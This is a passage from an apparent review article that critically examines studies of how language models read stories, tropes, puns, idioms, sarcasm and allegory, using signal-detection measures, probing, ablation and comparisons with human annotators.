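Chain-of-thought prompting greatly lowered ChatGPT's threshold for a positive label but hardly changed its ability to tell positive cases from negative ones. If the threshold had been the only change, raising the hit rate to 71.2% would have reduced precision from 17.96% to about 11.1%. Measured precision was 11.8%, so the lower threshold can account for the whole loss.

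The same calculation shows that all three models discriminated poorly. Given one film with a trope and one without, a reader with GPT-4's *d*′ would find the right film more convincing about 73% of the time, and one with ChatGPT's about 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. LLaMa-2 seemed unable to discriminate because it said "yes" to almost everything, but it did about as well as ChatGPT without chain of thought. That comparison depends heavily on assuming two equal bell curves, because the two models' thresholds are so far apart. Missing labels and synopses that omit the evidence would also lower *d*′ for any reader.

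On the full test, Su and colleagues ran GPT-4 with chain of thought only on the whole list of tropes at once, not on one trope at a time. On the smaller test, if GPT-4 had only lowered its threshold for saying a trope was present, it would normally have gained several hits along with the 77 false alarms. It may therefore have become slightly worse at telling true cases from false ones, but the difference is small and could be due to chance.

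A shift as large as ChatGPT's is not unusual when the prompt changes. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were AI-written after the prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of them were. Raising the stated share from 20% to 80% moved *c* by 1.19 on average and *d*′ by only 0.14. In a third of the comparisons, *c* didn't move at all because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. The worked example in the chain-of-thought prompt for tropes ended in "yes", which could have had a similar effect.

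### Arguments read as abuse

Su and colleagues instead attribute ChatGPT's loss of precision to hallucination, by which they mean that the model made up parts of the plot. For example, they say it might associate the trope Abusive Parents with parents arguing with their children. They warn that a system that makes this error could wrongly identify abuse in real families.

However, the argument may really be in the synopsis. If so, the model invented only its meaning, and the error is a better example of overinterpretation than of a made-up plot. The error could come from a low threshold, where the model treats an argument as much weaker evidence than a beating but still answers "yes" to both, or from poor discrimination, where it treats them as equally strong evidence. Su and colleagues don't print the synopsis or say how often the error occurred.

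They also point out that chain of thought lowered ChatGPT's F1 on 36 tropes, although it raised the average. A lower threshold for labeling a trope as present would have this uneven effect even without hallucination, because false alarms hurt F1 most when true cases are rare. By their count, the rarest trope occurs in 31 of the 825 test synopses and the most common in 187. If ChatGPT's hit and false-alarm rates were the same for every trope, the change would reduce F1 from 12% to 10% on the rarest and raise it from 27% to 43% on the most common.

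Su and colleagues suggest that a tendency to take fragments out of context "may contribute" to GPT-4's errors, but they don't count such cases. Abusive Parents was still one of GPT-4's five best tropes, even if the model overinterpreted family arguments.

### False alarms on broken puns

Neither *d*′ nor *c* shows what a model treats as evidence. To find out whether surface cues cause the false alarms, an experimenter has to compare false cases with and without those cues. *Pun Unintended* (Zangari and Marcuzzo, 2025) makes this comparison for puns, which have components, like tropes. A pun needs a word that suggests two meanings and a context that supports both.

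They first collected six phrasings that are common in English puns, such as "Old … never die, they just …". For each phrasing, they assembled 100 puns and 100 sentences that use it without a pun. For example, "I used to be a comedian, but my life became a joke" is a pun, but the same sentence ending in "chaotic" is not.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, identified 98.3% of the puns with a precision of 69.5%. Half of the sentences were puns, so it must have mislabelled about 43% of the others as puns. GPT-4o identified 88.1% with a precision of 79.7%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 22%. R1's *d*′, a measure of discrimination, comes to about 2.3 and GPT-4o's to 1.9. R1 therefore distinguished puns from other sentences at least as well as GPT-4o did, and it had more false alarms because it labelled sentences as puns more readily.

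In a second test, they ruined 200 puns by replacing the word that carried the joke. The original of one was "Long fairy tales have a tendency to dragon", which plays on "drag on". They replaced "dragon" in four ways:

- with a word of similar meaning, "wyvern";
- with a synonym for the other half of the pun, "prolong";
- with a phrase that sounds similar, "brag gone";
- with a random word, "tick".

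GPT-4o did best overall, but it correctly rejected only 33% of the sentences with a similar-sounding word and 59% of those with a synonym for the other half of the pun. Every model correctly rejected more than 80% of random sentences. The models therefore tended to accept sentences that had the form of a pun but lacked the double meaning, much as a keyword matcher would accept a story because it has a death and a grieving witness.

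Zangari and Marcuzzo suggest that the models may have repaired the puns while reading them. A model that did this would resemble the reader who gives the man in front of the lorry a motive. They also acknowledge that some of the altered sentences may still work as puns. A listener could well hear "drag on" in "brag gone", for example.

Precision on the six phrasings rose by 9.8 points when the prompt required models to name the pun word and the word it played on. This may be because a false answer is harder to support with two specific words than with a general explanation of why a trope applies.

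### Idioms, sarcasm and gestures

An idiom is a strong cue for its figurative meaning, but people sometimes use the same words literally. For example, a cook who "spills the beans" may have dropped a tin of beans. In *Multilingual Idioms in Sentences and Conversations Across High-, Medium-, and Low-Resource Languages*, Almheiri, Elbouardi and colleagues (2026) tested models on both uses in 18 languages and dialects, asking them to choose among the figurative meaning, the literal meaning and two wrong answers.

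On idioms in Chinese, Japanese and Russian, GPT-5.2 was right on 97.0% of figurative uses and 35.2% of literal ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98.6% and 40.2%. GPT-5.2 gave the correct figurative meaning for 97.8% of these idioms without any context, so it may often have answered with a memorized meaning instead of the one that fitted the sentence. But the question was "What does the phrase mean?", and the dictionary meaning is a reasonable answer even when the sentence uses the words literally. Almheiri and colleagues included no human score to show how many people would read the question that way.

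Sarcasm detection provides a clearer case of a model supplying a missing component. *SarcasmMiner* (2026) describes a model, trained on labelled video clips, with a false-positive rate of 0.45. In one clip, a speaker is sincerely delighted to be going to the International Space Station and calls it "a trip to the heavens". Sarcasm often involves strong praise for something ordinary. The model treated the speaker's enthusiasm as a sign of sarcasm and made up the ordinary part by describing the trip as a mundane event.

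One test of gesture interpretation includes people. In *Mind the Motions*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) took short clips from films, sitcoms and reality shows and asked what a person's movement revealed. Some movements were easy to notice but revealed nothing in particular.

| Reader | Right when the movement had a meaning | Right when it had none |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | 76.3% | 86.3% |
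| People without psychological training | 63.3% | 73.3% |
| OpenAI's o1 | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 65.5% | 30.0% |

The models matched the untrained people on meaningful movements but did much worse on meaningless ones. Both groups of people did better on the meaningless movements. This pattern is consistent with the models having a lower threshold than people for finding a meaning. Neither model is recent, so newer ones may behave differently.

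### Hidden meanings that models miss

Other tests find mostly the opposite error, in which models read too literally. *PILAPS* (2026) tested eight models on what speakers imply in English and Chinese. On the items its researchers constructed, literal readings made up 78.92% of the models' errors in English and 65.95% in Chinese. On longer dialogues with humour, irony and indirect remarks, literal readings made up a larger share of models' errors than of people's. *VakyArth* (2026) reports a similar bias in Indian languages. Four models judged whether a statement followed from an utterance or contradicted it. In 53.8% of the cases where the right answer was "contradiction", often because the speaker didn't mean the words literally, the models answered that the statement followed.

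These results don't rule out keyword reliance, which could cause both overinterpretation and overly literal readings. A familiar idiom could lead a model to choose a figurative meaning that the context doesn't support. *PILAPS* suggests that models may prefer literal answers because those share more vocabulary with the original remark, which could lead them to miss irony that the context makes plain.

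Models can also miss metaphors about as often as they add them. *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) compared a specially trained GPT-4.1 mini with human coders on 19 texts. Where they disagreed about the meaning of whole phrases, only the human coders marked a metaphor in 22 cases, and only the model did in 26.

The most relevant study for narrative is about allegory. Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026), in *Beneath the Surface*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write ten stories about each of 27 historical events without naming the events or anyone involved. In the story about the Great Depression, the planet Xylos runs on an energy called chronitons. The supply fails, citizens rush to withdraw their stored energy, and the storage banks collapse. The planet's leader then puts up barriers that cut off trade and make everything worse.

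Gemini 2.5 Flash and several other models then analysed the stories in three roles. For the general reader role, the researchers asked the model what it thought of the story and requested a detailed analysis. For the critic role, they described the model as a famous critic for the *New York Times*. For the historian role, they described it as a Harvard historian and asked whether the story alluded to a real event. They counted an answer as correct if it identified the event.

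| Model | General reader | Critic | Historian | Historian, told the author's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.8% | 61.5% | 93.0% | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 45.0% | 44.8% | 65.2% | 69.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.9% | 25.6% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.2% | 11.1% | 63.0% | 72.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.1% | 14.1% | 50.7% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.3% | 8.1% | 48.9% | 53.0% |

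GPT-5-mini identified 5% of the events when prompted to read as a general reader and 63% when prompted to read as a historian. It could evidently connect many of the stories with their events, but it didn't do so, or didn't mention the connection, until it was prompted to. This looks more like a high threshold for drawing or reporting a parallel than an inability to recognize one. A good answer to the general prompt can also discuss a story's characters and themes without mentioning history.

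The author's name helped because the researchers chose one to suit the event, such as an Indian name for an event in India. This cue from outside the story considerably narrows down the possible events. A human critic might use it the same way.

Every story in this test had a hidden event, so the test could not measure false alarms, and finding an allegory in every story would not lower a model's score. A low threshold for seeing allegory would help only so much, because naming the right event is much harder than saying "yes". Still, the scores don't show how often the historian's prompt would lead a model to find history in a story with no hidden event. Ahuja and colleagues acknowledge that the stories weren't subtle, and they didn't test people.

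Another of their experiments does include innocent stories. In a game, one model writes stories that hide a banned political topic, and two others read them as a cultural critic, who should notice the topic, and a state inquisitor, who should not. For comparison, the researchers had a model write only about a state-approved topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing the critic, wrongly found the banned topic in an average of about 0.7 of these stories per ten-story game, a false-alarm rate of roughly 7%.

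Every author hiding a topic did much worse when the inquisitor's notes described them as an opponent of the state. GPT-5, the most successful author on average, never got a banned topic past the inquisitor in those games. A suspicious reader is right to look harder, but the same suspicion would produce more false alarms when the author is harmless.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Newer models can reason at length before they answer, which gives them a chance to reject a first impression. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this reasoning by varying only how long each model reasoned. One test sentence was "Some boys play". Most listeners infer that not all the boys play, although strict logic allows that all of them might.

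In 30 of 40 open models, reasoning made the strictly logical reading of "some", "or", or both more common. GPT-5 inferred "not all" from "some" 21 percentage points less often at high effort than at minimal effort. Exceptions included DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which made this inference 9 points more often with reasoning on.

The effect also depended on the length of the reasoning. After 128 tokens, roughly a short paragraph, Qwen3-8B drew the inference 37 points more often than with no reasoning. When it reasoned for as long as it chose, it drew the inference 28 points less often. Kou and colleagues conclude that models tend to accept the richer meaning early and reject it later. The explanations in the 2024 trope experiments were only a few sentences long, so they may have ended after the model proposed a meaning but before it checked it, though nobody appears to have tested this with stories.

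Longer reasoning didn't make models more literal about everything. It raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 10.7 points on figurative language and 17.5 points on indirect answers, both of which depend on context. Recognising a trope also depends on context, so these gains may be a better guide to trope recognition than the results for "some" and "or". But accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model over-read less.

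Reasoning has not removed false alarms in the studies that looked at them directly. DeepSeek-R1 reasons before answering, but it still had a 43% false-alarm rate on sentences phrased like puns. *The Idola Tribus of AI* (2025) asked models to explain series that had no pattern. Reasoning models were right more often than others, but they still claimed to find patterns, and OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed a pattern after recognising that it was wrong. No one seems to have published hit and false-alarm rates for the reasoning models of 2026 on tropes or morals.

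## Explanations, definitions and internal representations

A model's errors give some evidence of how it reads, but it may still reach a right answer by relying on a surface cue. To find out whether models understood the story, researchers have read their explanations, asked them to define the concepts they apply, and examined their internal representations.

### Right answers with unsound reasons

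With chain of thought, the models in the 2024 trope study had to define the trope, explain why the plot depicts it, and list the sentences that contain the evidence. Su and colleagues looked at 30 correct "yes" answers and found unsound reasoning in 13 of them (43%).

They don't report who judged the reasoning, what counted as sound, which model wrote the explanations or how they chose the 30. The phrase "we observe" suggests that the researchers judged the reasoning themselves. Even if every judgement was right and the sample was random, 13 out of 30 is compatible with a true rate from about 27% to 61%.

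Su and colleagues print one example, which concerns Chekhov's Gunman, a character who seems insignificant at first and later matters. Jimbo works at Bio-Test, a facility that holds animals. He bribes a guard, takes a monkey to California to sell on the black market, catches a virus from it and infects other people. The model wrote that this "initially seems like a minor detail" and that Jimbo becomes important by spreading the virus. The answer was correct, but Su and colleagues object that nobody watching a film about a biological disaster would think a character connected with Bio-Test was unimportant.

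The model's evidence shows that Jimbo matters later, but not that he seems minor at first, which the definition also requires. The synopsis introduces him through the theft that starts the outbreak. The model supplied the missing component without evidence, like the reader who decides that the man in front of the lorry meant to save someone. However, synopses often leave out the scene that first makes a character seem minor, so the text may not have contained enough for a sound explanation.

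The paper's appendix has a clearer example, in a sample showing the format of ChatGPT's output. The trope is Adorkable, a socially awkward but lovable character. ChatGPT answered "yes" because of a man named Gary, and as evidence it cited his being killed by an anaconda, which leaves Denise devastated. That may show that somebody loved Gary, but not that he was awkward. The rest of the explanation only repeats the definition with Gary's name in it. The paper doesn't mention whether TV Tropes lists Adorkable for this film.

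A model with a high false-alarm rate can be expected to give many unsound explanations. On the full test, ChatGPT with chain of thought said "yes" to about 71% of true cases and 47% of false ones. If it really recognised the trope in a share *r* of the true cases and guessed "yes" in the rest at its false-alarm rate of 46.6%, then *r* + (1 − *r*) × 0.466 = 0.712, so *r* is about 46%. The other 25 points of its 71% would come from guesses, so about 35% of its correct "yes" answers would be lucky. The same calculation gives about 24% for GPT-4 without chain of thought. The 43% that Su and colleagues observed is higher than both, but with only 30 cases, the difference from ChatGPT's figure could easily be chance.

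A sound explanation doesn't prove understanding either, because a model may not have reached its answer in the way it describes. Pita (2026), in *Correct codes for the wrong reasons?*, illustrates this with a boy and a robot, B9, who find an inscription in a cave. The inscription mentions a deep path, a stone that closed behind three people, and their last breath. B9 concludes it is a warning. The boy has learned that a warning turns the reader away from the dead, while a consecration keeps the dead present and directs the reader to follow them. The inscription ends by directing the reader to follow the three, so he decides it is a consecration.

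B9 matched the vocabulary of death, which both kinds of text share. Pita argues that even if B9 later agreed with the boy about every inscription and gave good reasons, an observer couldn't tell whether it had applied those reasons or had found a better surface cue and added the reasons afterwards. So although an unsound explanation gives some reason to doubt a right answer, a sound one doesn't show how the model reached it.

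### Adding definitions to the prompt

Models might also give poor answers because they don't know what the tropes mean. In a pilot, Su and colleagues asked models to define tropes and give examples, and concluded that the models had a basic understanding of them. The researchers then added a general explanation of tropes and definitions of all 95 to the prompt that gave ChatGPT the full list.

ChatGPT's F1 fell from 13.19% to 9.93%, its precision from 24.60% to 16.01%, and its recall from 9.01% to 7.19%. For an average film, these figures mean that it named about 3.4 tropes instead of 2.8 but got slightly fewer right. The researchers describe the change as insignificant, although F1 fell by a quarter.

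Ignorance of the definitions is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of ChatGPT's low scores. But the test was poorly suited to showing whether definitions help. Adding them made a long prompt much longer, and ChatGPT already missed more than nine in ten tropes when it had to consider the whole list at once. Su and colleagues don't report adding a single definition to a question about a single trope, or repeating the test with GPT-4. In the later study of tropes in video, checking a film against each part of a definition raised the score. A model may need to apply the parts of a definition one at a time, and putting the definition in the prompt doesn't by itself make it do so.

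### Defining a concept and using it

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) studies the gap between defining a concept and applying it. The title refers to Potemkin villages, facades with nothing behind them.

They argue that exams work for people because, although an exam contains only a few of the possible questions about a concept, people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly. Someone who gives the right definition can therefore usually recognise and write a haiku too.

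In the researchers' formal definition, *X* is the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples. An interpretation *f* assigns 1 to each string that it treats as valid and 0 to the others, and *f*\* is the correct interpretation. *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people can have. A keystone set *S* is a minimal set of strings such that any *f* in *F*ₕ that agrees with *f*\* on every string in *S* must equal *f*\*.

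The guarantee covers only interpretations in *F*ₕ. If a model can have an interpretation outside *F*ₕ, it may agree with *f*\* on everything in *S* and still differ from it elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding. For example, a model might explain that a Heroic Sacrifice requires a choice to protect others and still label the roadside accident as one, which a person who could give that explanation would be unlikely to do.

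They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The dataset has 3,159 labelled data points. The models' definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers scored it on three tasks:

- Classification: decide whether an example is a case of the concept.
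- Generation: write an example that meets certain constraints. For instance, it might have to involve friendship, use dialogue and include the word "gravity".
- Editing: change an example so that it becomes, or stops being, a case of the concept, for instance by completing a haiku with a missing part.

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on these tasks. For classification, the researchers doubled it so that a rate of 1 would mean guessing. The overall rates they report are 0.55, 0.40 and 0.40. The table shows the share of wrong answers without the doubling, and its figures for each field are averages over the seven models.

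| Concepts | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |
| Overall | 28% | 40% | 40% |

Classification is the task most like labelling tropes. The models had just defined the literary techniques correctly, but they still misclassified 27% of the examples, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Only four of the 12 techniques depend mainly on meaning: analogy, paradox, enthymeme (an argument with an unstated premise) and accismus (pretending to refuse something one wants). The others depend on sound, metre or grammar. Accismus is the most like a trope, because a reader has to compare what a character says with what the character wants. The paper gives error rates for each field but not for each technique, so it doesn't show how the models did on accismus.

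Generation requires skills besides understanding. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every generation task in game theory, but these tasks were demanding. One type required a three-by-three table of payoffs with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player can do better without another doing worse. A person who understood the idea could still make a mistake in the table. Game theory also accounted for 630 of the 791 judgements on editing, so the overall editing rate mostly reflects that field.

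### Objections to the Potemkin study

*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, challenges the researchers' starting assumption. It argues that students do memorise definitions and standard problems without understanding them, and that the researchers offer no way to prove that a definition is a sufficient test. The post also criticises the use of 40 Reddit posts as material for the biases, the lack of a human baseline, and the doubled rates. However, it wrongly halves the rates for all three tasks, when the researchers had doubled only the classification rate. The models failed 40% of the generation and editing tasks, not the 20% that halving gives.

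The missing human baseline is the most serious of these problems, because the argument depends on what people would do. Mancoridis and colleagues print failures that no one who understood the concept would make, but they selected those examples to show such failures. To show that the models misunderstand in ways people don't, they would have needed to test people who gave correct definitions on the same tasks. For the biases, three experts labelled each Reddit post and the majority label was used, but the paper doesn't report how often the experts disagreed.

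Because a single definition may be too weak a test of understanding, the researchers ran a further analysis that credited a model with understanding only if it had also classified several examples correctly. Its performance on the remaining examples improved only modestly. A correct definition from one of these models therefore did not reliably show that it could apply the concept, whether or not people would do better.

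### Whether models agree with themselves

A model that misapplies a concept may have a stable but mistaken idea of it, or no stable idea. To tell these apart, Mancoridis and colleagues had nine models write examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked them in a separate query whether each one fit the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 31%, where guessing would give 50%. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, contradicted themselves in at most 2% of cases. Although DeepSeek-R1 was consistent, it still misclassified about 20% of the literary examples in the main test.

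In another test, models wrote new questions, answered them, produced a subtly wrong version of each answer, and graded both versions. The grades differed from the expected ones in 31% of cases. The researchers double this to 0.62 and call it a lower bound on the potemkin rate, because every mismatch involves a mistake, while an error the grader overlooks produces no mismatch. That reasoning supports 31% as a lower bound, but not 0.62. Some mismatches may also occur only because a model failed to write a wrong answer when told to.

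o3-mini did well on the first test and poorly on the second, with mismatches in 33% of cases. The grading instructions may be part of the reason. They told the model to accept an answer only if it was completely correct, including the reasoning, which could encourage a careful model to find fault with good answers.

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) repeated this kind of test on ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with 491 concepts from general, medical and financial questions. When a model had produced a valid example of a concept, it later accepted the example about 19 times in 20.

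Their tests of reasons are closer to the problem of unsound explanations. In one, a model had to give a right answer with a deliberately flawed reason, and later judge that reason. On average, about 79% of a model's judgements matched what it had set out to write. GPT-4o's judgements always matched, while GPT-5's matched no more often than chance. In another test, the reason had to be incomplete rather than wrong, and the average match rate across all ten models was no better than chance.

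When a model explains why a story fits a trope, the main risk is that the explanation is incomplete. An explanation of a Heroic Sacrifice that mentions the death and the grieving witness, but not the choice to save someone, is accurate but omits the most important element. However, because this test relies on the model's own verdict, a mismatch could mean either that the model overlooked an omission in its explanation or that the explanation omitted nothing.

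A model that labelled every story with a death and a grieving witness a Heroic Sacrifice would agree with itself perfectly, even on stories where the label was wrong. In a medical comparison, the most self-consistent models also repeated more of the errors that physicians had confirmed, even after the researchers accounted for scores on a medical exam. The comparison covered only ten models, however, and within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept. A general readiness to answer "yes" could also make a model look consistent, and Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they haven't fully separated this tendency from self-consistency.

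### What a probe can find

All of this evidence comes from what models write. Researchers can also look at a network's activations, the numbers that its layers compute as it processes a text. A probe is a small classifier trained on those activations. To probe for Heroic Sacrifice, researchers would run a model on many labelled synopses, record its activations and train the probe to predict the labels from them. If the probe then did well on new synopses, the activations would contain information that distinguishes films with a sacrifice from films without one. Researchers keep probes simple to limit how much of the classification the probe itself can compute.

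That information could still be a surface cue. If most of the sacrifices in the training set involved bombs, a probe could succeed by detecting whether a synopsis mentioned a bomb. Success on ordinary synopses would then be no better evidence of the model's understanding than a high F1 score.

McGovern and colleagues compared probing with prompting in NARB, a benchmark that takes its narratives from ARN. The model or probe ranks candidates by how closely they parallel an anchor story, and the correct candidates illustrate the same proverb as the anchor. A second task uses 80 Latin sermons by Augustine of Hippo, and its correct candidates are phrases that share a rhetorical pattern with the anchor, as "strength might be weakened" does with "health might be wounded".

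The scores are mean average precision. Each correct candidate in an anchor's ranking gets a precision, which is the share of candidates up to and including it that are correct. If the two correct candidates rank first and fourth, their precisions are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 0.75. The final score is the mean of these averages over all anchors, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Method | Narrative parallels | Rhetorical parallels |
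|---|---|---|
| Llama, best probe | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Llama 1B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Llama 8B, prompted | 0.35 | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, prompted | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance in the text alone | – | 0.98 |

On the narrative task, probing and prompting gave the Llama models the same low score, 0.35. McGovern and colleagues conclude that these models encode narrative parallels weakly and that prompting recovers about as much as they encode. But the prompted models may have been ranking the stories at random. Llama 1B ranked a right candidate above a wrong one in 49% of pairs and Llama 8B in 45%, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a random order would also score roughly 0.35.

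If the probes' candidate sets had a similar share of right answers, the probes were also close to the floor. The paper doesn't give the numbers of right and wrong candidates, so a reader can't calculate the floor directly. Training helped the probes a little, since simply comparing the activations of two stories scored 0.32. But the agreement between probing and prompting may only mean that both methods found almost nothing.

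GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked the right candidate higher in 89% of pairs. Strong language models can therefore do this task well, although surface resemblance may have helped them with the near analogies. Outside researchers can't probe these two models because the companies don't release the weights.

### Rhetorical parallels and distance

In the rhetorical results, a probe on Llama 1B's activations scored 0.93, while the same model scored 0.18 when prompted. McGovern and colleagues conclude that the activations contain the rhetorical structure but that the model fails to use it when following instructions.

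Their own control makes this doubtful. A method that used only the distance between two phrases in the sermon scored 0.98, and adding the activations made no real difference. Parallel phrases are usually close together, while the wrong candidates came from elsewhere in the same sermon. The model had processed each sermon as a whole, so neighbouring phrases shared much of their context and probably had similar activations. A probe could therefore do very well just by detecting which phrases were close together.

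The researchers removed this cue for the prompted models by shuffling the candidates. The probe could use distance, so the gap between its score of 0.93 and the 0.18 from prompting doesn't show that Llama had recognised the rhetorical pattern. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 0.90 without the cue, so the phrases themselves contain enough information to solve the task.

Even when a probe detects the right information, the model may not use it. McGovern and colleagues repeat this warning from an earlier review of probing. For example, a model's activations might record that the man pushed the woman out of the road, while its answer about Heroic Sacrifice depended only on his death. A failed probe is also inconclusive, because the information may be present in a form that a simple classifier can't detect.

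Activations can also contain specific and abstract information together. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, split the representation of a word such as "walk" into a part for the word, a part for its grammatical class, and a part specific to that word in that class. They found all three parts in each of the six pretrained language models they examined. They also point out that a system that only stores examples can make predictions that look as if it has learned abstractions. Single words are far simpler than plots, but if models represent stories similarly, evidence that a model represents a story's vocabulary wouldn't rule out that it also represents the story's structure.

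### Switching off narrative components

Researchers can test whether a model uses part of its network by switching that part off and seeing what changes, a method called ablation. In *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) applied ablation to narrativity, the degree to which a text reads as a story. They scored narrativity from 1 to 5 by averaging three ratings: agency (characters who act and experience things), event sequencing (a clear order of events) and world building (a setting the reader can imagine).

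The researchers studied three older or smaller models, GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and looked for three kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions in the text. Neurons are the individual units of a layer. Features come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's activations as a combination of many features, few of which are active at once. The researchers selected every component whose activity had a correlation of at least 0.5 with the narrativity ratings that language models had given 13,530 short texts. In Llama, they found 28 heads, 4,157 neurons and 1,211 features.

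They then ablated each set and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next word in 394 other texts, which people had rated. Removing Llama's narrative features worsened prediction more for more story-like texts, with a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.04 for random sets of the same size. The results for features were similar in the other two models, while those for attention heads were weak.

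Ablation also changed what the models wrote. Removing all of Llama's narrative features lowered the agency rating of its texts by 1.53 points, compared with 0.06 for random features. Its stories normally scored 4.05 for agency, and removing only the features most closely linked to agency lowered that score by 2.38 points. In one example, when prompted for a story about repairing a bicycle, the intact model described a rider who swerved to avoid a car and hit a pothole. Without the agency features, it wrote instructions that began by calling bicycle repair a task that requires patience.

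The table shows the effect on three multiple-choice tests. Each figure is the change in accuracy after removing the narrative features minus the change after removing random ones, in percentage points.

| Test | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the ending of a short English story | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| Questions about events in personal blogs | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| Elementary science questions | +2.6 | −0.3 |

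These results show that the models use the selected features, which a probe cannot show. But the correlation of 0.84 follows partly from how Liu and colleagues chose the features. They selected features that were more active on story-like texts, so ablating them was bound to remove more activity on those texts. The random sets were also an easy comparison, because few features are active at once and most of those in a random set would have been inactive on a given text. A set matched for activity as well as number would have been a stronger control. The science questions partly fill this role, since the ablation did not harm performance on them to a comparable degree.

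It is also unclear what the features represent. Liu and colleagues looked up automatically written descriptions of them. Some mention emotional experiences or sequences of events, while others mention punctuation and sentence endings, including the description of a Gemma feature whose correlation with narrativity is 0.86. Punctuation differs between stories and explanations, so a feature could correlate strongly with narrativity without representing anything about characters or events. Because the researchers removed whole sets of features at once, they can't tell which ones produced the effects.

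The three parts of narrativity didn't separate cleanly either. Removing the features linked to agency lowered event-sequencing ratings more than removing the features linked to event sequencing did. The researchers suggest that the models' representation of narrative is centred on agents. They also warn that using story tasks to show that narrative features support general reasoning would be circular.

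Narrativity is much broader than any trope. The roadside accident and the roadside sacrifice both have characters, a sequence of events and a setting, so a feature that tracks narrativity could respond equally to both. To learn how a model tells them apart, researchers would have to find a component that responds to the man's reason for stepping into the road and show that removing it changes the model's answer.

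## Comparisons with human annotators and behaviour in use

Researchers who need thousands of texts labelled now use language models for much of the work, and they usually check the labels against those of trained people. These comparisons use real texts and categories that have a practical use. But nobody has separated the cues from the relations in such texts, so a model can agree with people without reading as they do.

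### Cohen's kappa

Two annotators who label at random will still agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which two annotators agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says "yes", then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ)

Like Krippendorff's alpha, κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level of agreement expected by chance. The same raw agreement can give very different values of κ. Two annotators who agree on 90% of cases have a κ of 0.80 if each says "yes" half the time, but 0.44 if each says "yes" nine times in ten.

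A high κ doesn't show how either annotator reached the answers. The crude reader who reports a Heroic Sacrifice whenever a main character dies has a κ of 0.35 with a perfect reader on the ordinary synopses, but 0.82 on the war films, where most such deaths are sacrifices.

### Spoken stories in Mandarin

In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared models with human annotators on stories that Mandarin speakers told aloud from six pictures. In one set of pictures, a dog chases a mouse and runs into a tree. A boy then climbs the tree to fetch his balloon, and the dog steals sausages from his bag.

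Annotators check each story for 17 elements. Two are the time and the place. The other 15 are the same five elements in each of the three episodes, illustrated here with the sausages:

- the initiating event, a perception or feeling that prompts the character to act (the dog sees the sausages);
- the goal (it wants to eat them);
- the attempt (it grabs them);
- the outcome (it eats them);
- the reaction (it is pleased).

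A dog and sausages can appear in all five, so those words alone can't tell an annotator which element a sentence expresses.

Two trained people independently labelled 64 stories by 32 speakers, making 1,088 judgements each. Their agreement (κ) was 0.872. The researchers also measured each model's agreement with each person and averaged the two κ values. The average was 0.794 for DeepSeek-R1 (a reasoning model), 0.751 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.725 for Qwen3-max-preview and 0.530 for a much smaller model with 14 billion parameters.

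| Element | Two people | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 | Small model | Mean of the four models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.000 | 0.966 | 0.965 | 0.929 | 0.867 | 0.932 |
| Outcome | 0.888 | 0.857 | 0.829 | 0.851 | 0.718 | 0.814 |
| Place | 0.905 | 0.559 | 0.826 | 0.890 | 0.791 | 0.767 |
| Reaction | 0.924 | 0.774 | 0.844 | 0.801 | 0.493 | 0.728 |
| Goal | 0.853 | 0.791 | 0.672 | 0.680 | 0.280 | 0.606 |
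| Initiating event | 0.747 | 0.751 | 0.573 | 0.377 | 0.309 | 0.503 |
| Attempt | 0.730 | 0.630 | 0.454 | 0.407 | 0.308 | 0.450 |

The models agreed with people far better on time and outcome than on initiating events and attempts. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to wording. Phrases such as "one day" indicate the time, and Mandarin marks a completed action with a particle, while identifying an initiating event requires linking a character to something the character notices.

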